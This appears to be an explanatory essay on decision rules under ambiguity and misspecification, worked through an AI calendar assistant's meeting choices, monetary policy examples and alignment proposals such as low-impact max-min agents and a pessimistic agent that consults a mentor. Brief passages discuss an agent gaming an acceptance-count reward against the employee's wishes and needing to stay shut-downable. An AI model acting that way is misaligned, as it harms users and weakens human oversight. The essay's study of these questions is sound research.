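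Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom because mixing can act as a hedge. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion, and a bet on red looks as good as a bet on black. If the two bets are mixed so that a fair coin decides whether the bettor wins, whichever ball comes out, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. Someone who is averse to ambiguity may well prefer this mixture to either bet, but the full independence axiom rules that preference out. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom allows it. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one.

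They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. For anyone who isn't indifferent between all options, only one closed and convex set fits.

The set can be limited to some of the possible distributions. The scores of −6 and 1 apply to an assistant that allows any weight on Want from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that it considers only weights from 0.6 to 0.8. Both active options are better under Want, so the worst case for each is a weight of 0.6. Moving everything then scores 3.6 and the slots score 2.8, so the max-min assistant moves all her meetings. If the range went down to 0.5, the scores would be 2 and 2.5, and it would offer the slots. We therefore need to know how wide the set is to predict much about a max-min system's behaviour.

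Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish their rule from one that Savage discussed, which minimises the largest regret. Regret is how much less utility an option gives than the best option under the same model. The largest regret is 7 for moving everything, 6 for offering the slots and 10 for changing nothing, so this rule also selects the slots. The two rules happen to agree for these numbers. If moving everything were worth 12 under Want instead of 10, the largest regret for the slots would rise to 8 and the regret rule would select moving everything. The max-min rule would still select the slots, because each option's worst case would be unchanged.

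Max-min is attractive because its choice guarantees the employee an expected benefit of at least 1 if either Want or Pressure is right, which is more than any other option on the list guarantees. The assistant doesn't have to defend a number such as 0.7 to use it. But if Want is right, this choice gives the employee 6 units less than the best option would. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* warns that focusing only on bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions.

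### Keeping beliefs apart from caution

An assistant that offers the slots under max-min may have little information about the employee, or its designers may have made it cautious. The set C reflects both, so if C grows, we cannot tell from the set alone whether the agent has become less informed or more averse to ambiguity. We could define C as exactly the models the agent believes possible, but then every agent would have the same extreme attitude to ambiguity.

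Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that separates them. An option's score is

Σ p(m) φ(U(a, m)),

where φ is an increasing function. The weights p(m) represent the agent's beliefs, and the shape of φ represents its attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the agent ranks options as model averaging does. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, a drop in utility under a bad model counts for more than an equal rise under a good one.

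The axioms appear in an earlier draft by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002). Under them, the agent maximises expected utility both when the odds are known and when it bets on which model is right, although it may be more cautious about the second kind of bet. It also values any ordinary option as if it were a bet on which model is right. To the assistant, moving all the meetings is a bet worth 10 if Want is right and −6 if Pressure is. The function φ measures how much more cautious the agent is about the models than about known odds. In the draft's example, someone puts a 20% chance on a certain expert being the best informed, but regards that figure as much less informed than a 20% chance in a lottery.

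One choice of φ is especially convenient. Let φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), where θ is a positive number that sets how averse to ambiguity the agent is. Converting the result back into units of utility gives the score

−θ ln Σ p(m) exp(−U(a, m)/θ).

At θ = 10, the exponential terms for moving everything are exp(−1) = 0.368 under Want and exp(0.6) = 1.822 under Pressure. Their weighted average is 0.7 × 0.368 + 0.3 × 1.822 = 0.804. The logarithm of 0.804 is −0.218, and multiplying by −10 gives a score of about 2.2. The same steps give the optional slots a score of about 3.0, so the assistant offers the slots.

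| θ | Move all meetings | Offer optional slots | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | −6 | 1 | slots |
| 1 | −4.8 | 2.1 | slots |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.0 | slots |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.1 | move all |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.1 | move all |
| very large | 5.2 | 3.1 | move all |

The choice changes somewhere between θ = 13.5 and θ = 14. The top row matches max-min and the bottom row matches averaging. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that max-min is the limit of their rule as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. The score for moving everything changes far more across the table than the score for the slots, because Want and Pressure differ far more on the value of moving everything.

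The exponential form follows from a further condition, which the draft calls constant ambiguity attitude. Under this condition, adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes the agent's choice. Among ambiguity-averse agents, only those with an exponential φ meet it. In an example from the draft, φ is the natural logarithm, and an option is worth 0.1 under one model and 0.3 under another, equally likely model. The agent prefers a sure utility of 0.18 to this option, but prefers the uncertain option if 50 is added to every outcome. With a logarithm, the assistant's decision to move the employee's meetings could therefore depend on where we put the zero of her utility scale, which is arbitrary.

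The exponential rule depends on the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility in the table has the same effect on the choice as halving θ. At θ = 20 the assistant moves all the meetings, but if every utility were doubled, it would offer the slots. A designer therefore can't pick a sensible θ without knowing how utility is scaled.

Some economists have questioned the rule's foundations because it relies on preferences between bets on which model is right, which may be impossible to settle. The draft acknowledges this and suggests replacing "model m is right" with something observable, such as which of several experts turns out to be the best informed. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) avoids such bets and derives the rule from preferences over ordinary options. It pays special attention to agents who believe that data could in principle reveal the true model.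 The employee's record of acceptances could not do so, because it fits Want and Pressure equally well.

The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that variations on Ellsberg's urn pose problems for the smooth rule. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a published reply, argues that the rule handles these cases naturally and that they show some of its advantages over max-min.

### The exponential score as a worst case

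Engineers reached the same formula from a different starting point. The equations for a real machine are only approximately right, so in robust control, engineers choose a policy that performs acceptably under every model close to a reference model. The assistant can likewise start from the weights 0.7 and 0.3 and calculate how badly an option could turn out if the weights were somewhat different.

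"Somewhat different" needs a measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of new weights q from original weights p is

KL(q, p) = Σ q(m) ln(q(m)/p(m)).

It is zero when the two sets of weights are the same and grows as they move apart. Now give each option the lowest value, over all possible reweightings q, of

Σ q(m) U(a, m) + θ KL(q, p).

The sum on the left is the option's average utility under the new weights. The term on the right penalizes departures from the original weights, so far-fetched reweightings count for less. At θ = 10, moving all the meetings gives the following totals.

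| Weight on Pressure | Average utility | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (original) | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.68 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.00 | −6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

The lowest total is about 2.2, at a weight of 0.68 on Pressure, and it equals the exponential score at θ = 10. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that the two always agree. At the minimum, a small change in any weight must leave the total unchanged, once we allow for the fact that the weights add up to one. This gives, for every model,

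U(a, m) + θ ln(q(m)/p(m)) + constant = 0.

Solving for the new weights gives

q(m) = p(m) exp(−U(a, m)/θ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(m) exp(−U(a, m)/θ).

The worst reweighting multiplies each model's original weight by a factor that is larger when the option does worse under that model. Taking logs gives ln(q(m)/p(m)) = −U(a, m)/θ − ln Z. Averaging this over q and multiplying by θ gives the penalty, −Σ q(m) U(a, m) − θ ln Z. Adding the average utility under q cancels the sum and leaves −θ ln Z, which is the exponential score.

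The derivation also gives the score's limits. When θ is very large, the penalty for even a slight reweighting exceeds any reduction it could make in the average, so the weights stay where they were and the score is the ordinary average. As θ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, all the weight moves to the model that is worst for the option, and the score becomes the option's lowest utility. This matches max-min only if every model starts with positive weight. Moving weight onto a model that began at zero makes the divergence infinite, so a model the assistant has excluded never affects the score, however small θ is.

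A designer can use the worst-case weights to check whether θ is reasonable. Setting θ to 10 means judging the full move roughly as if there were a 68% chance that the employee is only giving in to pressure, then raising the move's score somewhat because 68% is so far from 30%. At θ = 20, the worst-case weight is 49%. If 68% seems implausibly high given what is known about the office, θ should be higher. The worst-case weights also depend on the option. For the optional slots at θ = 10, the weight on Pressure rises only to 37%, because the two models disagree less about them. The weights are therefore not new beliefs about the employee, and using them to predict what she will do would be a mistake.

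Machine learning researchers now use the formula as well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives it for combining the scores of uncertain reward models in training.

### Doubting the weights and doubting the models

Changing the weights on Want and Pressure allows for the possibility that 0.7 is wrong, but not that both models are wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent argue in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023) that an agent should treat these doubts separately. They use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about how much weight each model deserves, and "misspecification" for the possibility that a model gives the wrong probabilities for outcomes.

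Separating doubt about the weights on the models from doubt about the models themselves corrects a confusion about robust control. Earlier theorists drew on Hansen and Sargent's work to write axioms for robust choice. Hansen and Sargent show that, if the unknown state of the world is which model is right, those axioms express doubt about the weights, whereas the original motivation for the work was the worry that the model itself might be wrong.

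For misspecification, the agent can apply the exponential formula inside a single model, to the outcomes that the model predicts. Want's value of 10 for moving everything, for example, is an average of 12 in nine weeks out of ten and −8 in the tenth, when the move ruins a family occasion. Suppose the assistant accepts that she likes evening meetings but doubts the figure of one week in ten. With a penalty parameter of 10 for this kind of doubt, the score is

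−10 ln(0.9 exp(−1.2) + 0.1 exp(0.8)) ≈ 7.1.

The worst case behind this score raises the chance of a ruined occasion from 10% to about 45%. Suppose the assistant averages across the models with its original weights and doubts none of the other figures. The score for moving everything falls from 5.2 to 0.7 × 7.1 + 0.3 × (−6), or about 3.1, which is almost the same as the score for the optional slots. The assistant therefore has little reason to prefer the full move, even though it fully trusts its 0.7 weight. Doubts about Pressure would lower the score further, though doubts about the slots would also lower the slots' score.

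An agent can have both kinds of doubt and set a separate parameter for each. Data may justify high trust in one but not the other. For example, a survey of similar workers could give the assistant good evidence for the 0.7 but none about how often evening meetings clash with family occasions.

Max-min might seem cautious enough to cover misspecification too. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, show that it isn't. They distinguish structured models, which have some substantive reasoning behind them, from unstructured ones, which are simply other probability distributions. Want and Pressure are structured, since each is an account of why the employee says yes. In the most tractable version of the rule that they propose, an option's score is the lowest value, over all distributions r, of

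expected utility under r + λ × (divergence of r from the nearest structured model).

The unstructured distributions form what Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a protective belt around the structured models. A lower value of the parameter λ means that the agent is more afraid that its models are wrong. When λ is infinite, the rule excludes every unstructured distribution and reduces to max-min over the structured models. An assistant that applies max-min to Want and Pressure is therefore as cautious as possible about which of them is right, but ignores the possibility that both are wrong.

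The assistant can do the same calculation in two steps. It first uses the exponential formula to lower each model's estimate, allowing for errors in that model, and then takes the lowest result. The resulting scores are never higher than those under plain max-min.

The belt leaves out any outcome that every structured model treats as impossible, because a distribution that gives a positive chance to an outcome has infinite divergence from a model that rules it out. If neither Want nor Pressure allows for the employee quitting her job over her calendar, no setting of λ will make the assistant take account of it. The rule therefore protects only against wrong odds for outcomes that at least one model includes. A designer can deal with missing outcomes only by adding to the models.

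### Whose attitude to ambiguity should count

At θ = 10 the employee gets a few optional slots, and at θ = 20 she gets an all-evening calendar, even though both assistants have the same beliefs about her. The evidence about her preferences doesn't determine θ, so somebody has to choose it.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask whose attitude an AI agent should follow when it acts for someone else. Their report, funded by OpenAI, deals mostly with risk and counts ambiguity aversion as one of several attitudes people might have. They describe two models: a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude, and an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude is set or tightly limited by its developers. They compare these with human working relationships. A personal assistant and a client agree between themselves how the assistant should act, while a lawyer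 must also follow professional standards.

The argument for the proxy is that people differ, as Dembo and colleagues' subjects did, and have to live with the results, so a fixed θ would suit some of them badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues also expect users to trust an agent less if it takes risks they would not take themselves.

An agent that copies a reckless user may harm other people, and its developers may then face legal, reputational and moral responsibility. A user's attitude to risk is also hard to determine. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices in hypothetical gambles do not predict their actual choices, and that different ways of measuring attitudes give inconsistent results.

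A developer also sees the problem across many users. Suppose a thousand employees have the same record of acceptances and a good survey shows that Want is true of 700 of them. Moving everyone's meetings would then produce an average gain of 5.2, and the developer could be almost certain of that average. But 300 people would still each lose 6. If 0.7 were only an engineer's guess, the developer couldn't be sure of the average either, because the same mistake would affect every calendar.

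Copying the employee's attitude to ambiguity raises another difficulty. In tests of ambiguity aversion, people bet on things they don't know, such as the contents of an urn. Here the assistant is the uncertain one, since the employee probably knows whether she likes evening meetings. To act as her proxy, it would need to learn how she wants to be treated by someone who might be wrong about her. A person who happily bets on unknown urns may still hate having her evenings filled on a guess. Inferring her wishes on this from her behaviour would bring back the original problem, since she may also find the assistant's bolder proposals hard to refuse.

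An assistant built on a language model may also start with an attitude that nobody chose. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models on simulated tasks such as steering a drone through uncertain wind and dividing money between investments using noisy signals. Some models showed stable attitudes to risk, and the paper argues that developers should understand and govern their models' existing attitudes. The tests concerned risk, so they do not show how these models would handle rival accounts of what a person wants. But a developer who writes θ = 10 into an assistant's instructions should check that the assistant behaves that way.

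## When each rule produces caution, and when it does not

Planning for the worst can make an agent more cautious or less, depending on what it stands to lose by acting and by doing nothing. In the calendar example, averaging moves all the employee's meetings, while the max-min rule offers her a few optional slots. This fits the common belief that planning for the worst makes an agent cautious. Around 2000, some economists came to believe the reverse, because several studies had found that a central bank that plans for the worst should react more strongly to inflation.

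### How averaging can make an agent cautious

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly a policymaker should respond to a problem when the effect of the response is uncertain. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, derives the answer for a policymaker who wants to keep something, such as inflation, at a target. Suppose inflation is off target by x. A response of size r moves it back by kr on average, but the effect of each unit of response varies around k with variance s. If the loss is the square of the gap that remains, the expected loss is

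(x − kr)² + sr²,

plus a constant for unrelated shocks. The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variability that the response itself adds. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to r is zero, so −2k(x − kr) + 2sr = 0, which gives

r = kx/(k² + s).

If the policymaker knows the effect exactly, s is zero and the best response is x/k, which closes the whole gap. With k = 1 and s = 0.25, the best response is only 0.8x.

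For example, suppose inflation is two points too high, and raising interest rates by one point lowers it by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. The mean effect is 1 and the variance is 0.25. Raising rates by two points leaves inflation either one point too high or one point too low, so the expected loss is 1. Raising them by 1.6 points leaves it either 1.2 points too high or 0.4 too low, and the expected loss falls to 0.8. The smaller increase leaves inflation 0.4 points too high on average, but the result varies by only 0.8 points either side of that average, instead of 1.

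This policymaker uses ordinary probabilities and is not averse to ambiguity. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024), vice chair Philip Jefferson called Brainard's principle a classic example of the Bayesian approach to uncertainty, which averages over possibilities according to their probabilities. The caution arises because a stronger response makes the result more variable, and that variability raises the expected squared loss. Uncertainty about unrelated shocks doesn't change the best response, because those shocks add the same expected loss whatever the policymaker does.

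The calendar assistant also averages, but it moves every meeting because a loss of 6 under Pressure is too small to outweigh the gain of 10 under Want. If the loss were greater than 13, the assistant would select the optional slots. An averaging agent can therefore be cautious if its models include severe enough losses.

### When planning for the worst means doing more

Now suppose the policymaker knows only that the effect per point lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and has no probabilities. Barlevy shows that if every possible effect is positive, the max-min response is x divided by the midpoint of the range. The midpoint here is 1, so the policymaker raises rates by the full two points. The loss is then at most 1, which occurs at either end of the range, whereas a rise of 1.6 points could lead to a loss of 1.44. Max-min therefore leads to a larger rise than averaging did with the same two extremes.

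Other ranges give very different answers for the same gap of two points.

| Possible effect of each point | Max-min response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.1 to 1.5 | 0 |

The rule balances the loss if the response turns out too weak against the loss if it turns out too strong. The policymaker does less if the effect might be very powerful, and more if it might be weak. But if the range of possible effects includes zero or negative values, no response can guarantee an improvement, so the policymaker does nothing.

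The last two rows show how abruptly the max-min choice can change. It is a large response just above zero and no response just below, although the two responses have almost the same worst-case loss there. If the true effect were near the middle of the range, the large response would almost close the gap, while inaction would leave it unchanged. Barlevy thinks some people will find it unappealing that small differences in one extreme case determine the choice.

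Central banks face a more complicated problem, because this year's inflation affects next year's. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) studies this problem with two equations for US inflation and output, estimated from postwar data. The central bank sets interest rates by multiplying inflation by one fixed number and the output gap by another, then adding the results. The output gap is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. Onatski and Stock looked for the best pair of numbers when the equations might be wrong.

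| What the policy guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in the model | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, largest single miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Largest tolerable model errors, which may vary over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The policy in the second row would have the bank raise rates by more than six points for each extra point of inflation. Onatski and Stock explain that an unstable economy that hardly responds to interest rates is a particularly bad case for a central bank. Only a forceful policy helps in that case, even though it makes the economy more volatile if the original equations are right.

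The result has exceptions. When Onatski and Stock allowed only errors that stay constant over time, the response to inflation became weaker than the benchmark. They also note that the policies in the second and third rows don't separate model error from bad luck, since an unlucky run of shocks alone could produce the worst case. The policy they prefer allows for model errors that can vary over time and is only somewhat more aggressive than the benchmark.

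Barlevy argues that the aggressive policies in such studies came from the economic models the researchers chose, rather than from worst-case reasoning. In one of Barlevy's simplified models, the policymaker doesn't know how long shocks last, only that the share of a shock that carries over to the next period lies between, say, 0.2 and 0.8. A mistake does more harm when shocks persist, because the misses persist too, so the max-min policymaker offsets more of the last shock than the midpoint of 0.5. Working through the model with these numbers gives a response of about 0.57. Barlevy points out that a policymaker who averaged over a symmetric range would also offset more than the midpoint. In both cases, the reason is that offsetting too little does more harm than offsetting too much.

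### When doing nothing may be the worst option

An assistant can also make a serious mistake by not acting. Suppose a different employee accepts nine in ten evening meetings, and the assistant considers moving all the employee's other meetings to the evening. The Pressure model is as before, but Want is replaced by a model called Need, in which the employee is having medical treatment in the mornings, hasn't told anyone at work, and will miss the treatment if nobody moves the morning meetings. The assistant gives Need a weight of only 0.1. The utilities are again invented, and zero now means an ordinary week in which nothing goes wrong.

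| Option | Utility under Need | Utility under Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | −12 | 0 |
| Move all meetings to the evening | 2 | −6 |

Averaging gives inaction 0.1 × (−12) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.2 and the move 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−6) = −5.2, so the assistant leaves the calendar alone. Under max-min, the assistant compares the worst case for inaction, −12, with the worst case for the move, −6, and moves everything on the employee's calendar because of a model with a 10% weight.

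A designer might instead score each option by how much better or worse it is than inaction. Inaction then scores 0 under both models, while the move scores 14 under Need and −6 under Pressure. The move's worst case is now −6, so the max-min assistant does nothing, even though neither the employee nor the assistant's beliefs have changed.

| Rule | Zero is an ordinary week | Zero is inaction |
|---|---|---|
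| Averaging | change nothing | change nothing |
| Max-min | move all | change nothing |
| Exponential smooth rule, θ = 1 | move all | change nothing |
| Exponential smooth rule, θ = 10 | change nothing | change nothing |
| Smallest largest regret | move all | move all |

Changing the baseline adds 12 to both options under Need and nothing under Pressure. This raises both averages by 1.2, so it doesn't affect which is higher. But it removes the worst case of inaction and leaves the worst case of the move unchanged. The exponential rule is unaffected by a change only if it adds the same amount under every model, and this one does not. The rule selects moving the meetings when θ is below about 2.9 with the first baseline, but never with the second. The baseline doesn't affect the regret rule, which compares options only within each model.

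In the first calendar example, the present calendar has a utility of zero by convention under both models, so the assistant never counts the harm of leaving things as they are. This convention suits an agent whose designers mainly fear what it might do, but it also makes a max-min agent let a disaster happen if preventing it involves a small loss under some other model.

### An agent that no candidate utility function counts against

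Some researchers want AI systems to have this bias towards inaction. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the hope that an AI pursuing its goals would avoid drastic changes to the world simply because they are drastic. Alignment researchers have proposed building such an agent with the max-min rule. The designers collect utility functions that might describe what people want, and shift each one so that its expected value is zero if the agent shuts down at once. The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across these functions is highest.

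Shutting down scores zero on every candidate, so the chosen policy can't score below zero on any of them. If one of the candidates is correct, people should expect to do at least as well as they would without the agent. This agent offers the first employee the optional slots, which are worth 4 or 1, and does nothing for the employee who may be having medical treatment.

The guarantee concerns averages, so a policy that satisfies it can still turn out badly. The guarantee also depends on what the agent knows. If people know of a danger that the agent doesn't, a policy may look harmless to the agent but harmful to them. To find the zero point, the agent has to predict what would happen without it, including what other AI systems people would build. The candidates also need a common scale. If one is much harder to raise above zero than the rest, the agent will put most of its effort into that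 one.

A larger set of candidates can paralyse the agent. If the set contains both a function and its negative, any expected gain on one is an equal loss on the other, so the agent can do nothing that affects either. A set built from behaviour alone would contain many such pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards shows that a person's behaviour cannot rule out that they want the exact opposite of what they choose. Unless designers exclude such candidates on other grounds, the agent can do little except shut down.

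Learning could shrink the set, and the max-min rule favors learning in a simple case. Suppose two utility functions are possible and the agent will receive a clue that points to the right one 75% of the time. It can pick an outcome worth 5 on the first function and 0 on the second, one worth the reverse, or a compromise worth 3 on both. Without the clue, it picks the compromise. If it follows the clue, its expected utility is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is right, so it prefers to learn, even if it has no probabilities for the two functions.

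Learning from a person's answers conflicts with the guarantee, which is only as good as the information the agent starts with. Suppose designers give the assistant a description of an employee detailed enough to predict the employee's answer to any question. The answer then has the same probability under every candidate, so it can't count as evidence for one over another. With less information at the start, the agent could learn more from the answer, but its guarantee would mean less. The original proposal offers no clear way to get both.

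### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with learning and with a mentor whom the agent can ask to act in its place. The mentor can be a person or a policy that people already know to be safe. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that its actions will bring. At every step, it does the following:

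1. It updates the probability of each world-model using Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a share β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst model in that set.
4. It decides whether to follow this policy or ask the mentor to choose the next action.

The parameter β sets how pessimistic the agent is. Probabilities determine which models enter the set, but don't otherwise affect the worst case. For the first employee, an agent following a rule like this would consider only Want if β were below 0.7, and would move every meeting. At higher values of β, it would also consider Pressure and offer the slots.

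For the employee who may be having treatment, the same calculation gives the opposite result, and greater pessimism makes the assistant intervene more, at least if it has no mentor to ask. At β = 0.85 the set contains only Pressure, and the assistant changes nothing. At β = 0.95 the set also contains Need, and the assistant moves every meeting if zero is an ordinary week.

The agent uses a separate rule to decide when to ask the mentor. It randomly draws one world-model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, using its current probabilities for each. It calculates X, the expected reward if the mentor behaved like that in that world, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It asks if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, and it always asks if Y is zero. If X is 0.7, Y is 0.4 and the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and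 2, the agent has a 15% chance of asking.

The agent needs this rule because pessimism discourages it from trying anything new. If it also judged the mentor by the worst case, it would have little reason to ask, since it has already found the policy with the best worst case. It is willing to ask because the random draw can select optimistic models as well as pessimistic ones.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. With a probability of at least

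1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here μ_E is a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is the probability the agent gives it at the start. (Cohen and Hutter write this quantity as a product of two others.)

Until E happens, μ_E and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can make μ_E less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, μ_E will probably stay in the set. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or, if every action scores zero, asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it beforehand.

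Protecting against an unlikely-sounding event requires extreme pessimism. If μ_E starts with a probability of one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.99999. The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and μ_E. Including every model that a computer program could express makes the assumption about the true world almost harmless, but then nobody could run the agent. Cohen and Hutter present this agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

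This agent avoids new events because its designers include, for each one, a model predicting that the event ends all reward. No evidence can rule that model out before the event happens. None of Want, Need and Pressure is such a model, so applying max-min to them gives no general protection against novelty. Even the full theorem covers only events that have never happened before. If the assistant or its mentor has already filled one week with unwanted meetings, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant won't fill another.

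The agent can also earn more reward than its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. This is welcome if the reward measures what people want. But if the reward is the number of proposals an employee accepts, the agent may learn to get more acceptances than its mentor did, whether or not the employee likes the meetings.

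### Whether averaging is protection enough

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether an agent needs any rule beyond averaging to deal with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argues that an agent can avoid this if its designers tell it how uncertain they are.

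In Armstrong's example, a robot loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a flag. If its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but drives over the vases. They could instead treat the baby as one example of things people value, and let the robot estimate from other examples that people value one in six kinds of object, at 10 points each. Its best route then loses 9 points for time and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. If the robot learns that the true share is one in three, it takes a route that crosses only one unknown object. At higher shares, it takes the longest and safest route. The robot only averages over what the objects might be worth, and it becomes more careful as it learns that more of them are likely to be valuable.

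The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. If people raise their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, but keep regretting the damage, the robot can notice the pattern and assume one in three.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replies that an average of several slightly wrong utility functions is itself a slightly wrong utility function, so optimising it hard should also be dangerous. Suppose every function runs from 0 to 1, and the correct one has a weight of 0.4 while the others have a combined weight of 0.6. A plan that scores 0 on the correct function and 1 on the rest averages 0.6, which beats a compromise that scores 0.55 on every function. Demski's rough analysis is that only a weight above one half guarantees that the correct function has any influence on the choice. For example, an agent that values paperclips and staples equally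 might make only paperclips if objects that serve as both are less efficient to produce.

The exponential smooth rule with θ = 1 gives the lopsided plan a score of about 0.48 and picks the compromise. At θ = 10, it picks the lopsided plan. Any agent that is close to averaging would also pick the lopsided plan.

In a comment on Demski's post, Armstrong replies that the one-half threshold applies only if value rises steadily with resources. If people would lose nearly everything when one important thing disappears, the correct function contains a steep loss, and the average will include part of it. A steep enough loss under Pressure has this effect on the calendar assistant. Demski also accepts that the actual situation is better than the worst case, because functions that fit the same evidence should mostly agree. But an agent that searches hard may find the unusual plans on which they disagree.

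Armstrong gives another argument against taking the minimum in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*. In his example, there are a trillion trillion things, only one of which is necessary for life to be worth living, and nobody knows which. An agent that averages will risk losing one of them for a good enough reason, while an agent that takes the minimum treats every one as essential. If one is already lost, the agent that takes the minimum will give up almost everything else of value for a tiny chance of getting it back. The calendar assistant responds to Need in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

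Armstrong concludes that anyone with a good reason to use a minimum could build that reason into the average, by asking how bad the feared problem is and how much is worth giving up to avoid it. Armstrong admits that this argument is not fully proven, and that a minimum may be safer in practice if people make mistakes by being overly clever when they try to write down all their uncertainty.

Demski doubts that they can write it down. The usual guarantees for averaging assume that one of the agent's models is true, but the world is far more complicated than any model an agent could hold. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, adds that the actions that look best are usually far from those designers have data on. The agent's starting assumptions then matter most where nobody has been able to check them. Armstrong agrees that if the models leave out something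 people care about, neither averaging nor taking the minimum will protect it.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how complete a set of models can be. Armstrong's robot example shows that averaging can produce caution when the set is good, and Demski's examples show that the true model may have little influence on the average when the weights are poor. These examples are not evidence of how often real systems would be in either situation.

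Caution also has a drawback under either rule. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's 2019 post, objected that an agent that stays uncertain forever could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. People would need to be able to shut it down before it used up too much, and Dai thought their safety would then depend mostly on that ability. Armstrong replied that a known loss of this kind can be worth accepting if the alternative is to maximise a single goal that is probably wrong.

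## How each rule can be exploited

An agent can make a series of choices that each look sensible and still end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Someone who controls when the agent receives offers and information may be able to lead it into such a series, and someone who controls which models it considers can change a single choice directly.

### An answer that leaves the assistant knowing less

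Suppose a good survey finds that exactly half of the people with the employee's record like evening meetings. Want and Pressure then each have a known probability of 0.5. Without the optional slots, the assistant can either move all her meetings, which is worth 10 or −6, or change nothing. The move has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. Its value under the max-min rule is also 2, because the odds are known.

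A colleague now tells the assistant whether she likes evening meetings. The colleague may know, may be guessing or may be lying, and the assistant has no idea which. Let r be the probability that the answer matches the truth, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Yes and no are equally likely whatever r is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Want after a yes is

0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r,

and after a no it is 1 − r. Either way, it could now be anywhere from 0 to 1. The assistant had a known even chance and now has no idea, and it could have predicted this before the colleague spoke. Max-min now values the move at −6.

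Statisticians call this dilation, meaning that the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the agent observes. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when it occurs. It can occur when an agent updates each member of a set of probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is the standard method according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Discarding models that predicted the answer badly would not help the assistant, because a yes has probability one half under every value of r.

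Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The disease may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. If the overall chance of tuberculosis is one in three, a doctor who ignores the address and guesses flu is wrong a third of the time. A max-min doctor who updates on the address loses all information about the disease and gets the best worst-case result by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation gives the best worst-case result when nothing is known about how it relates to the outcome.

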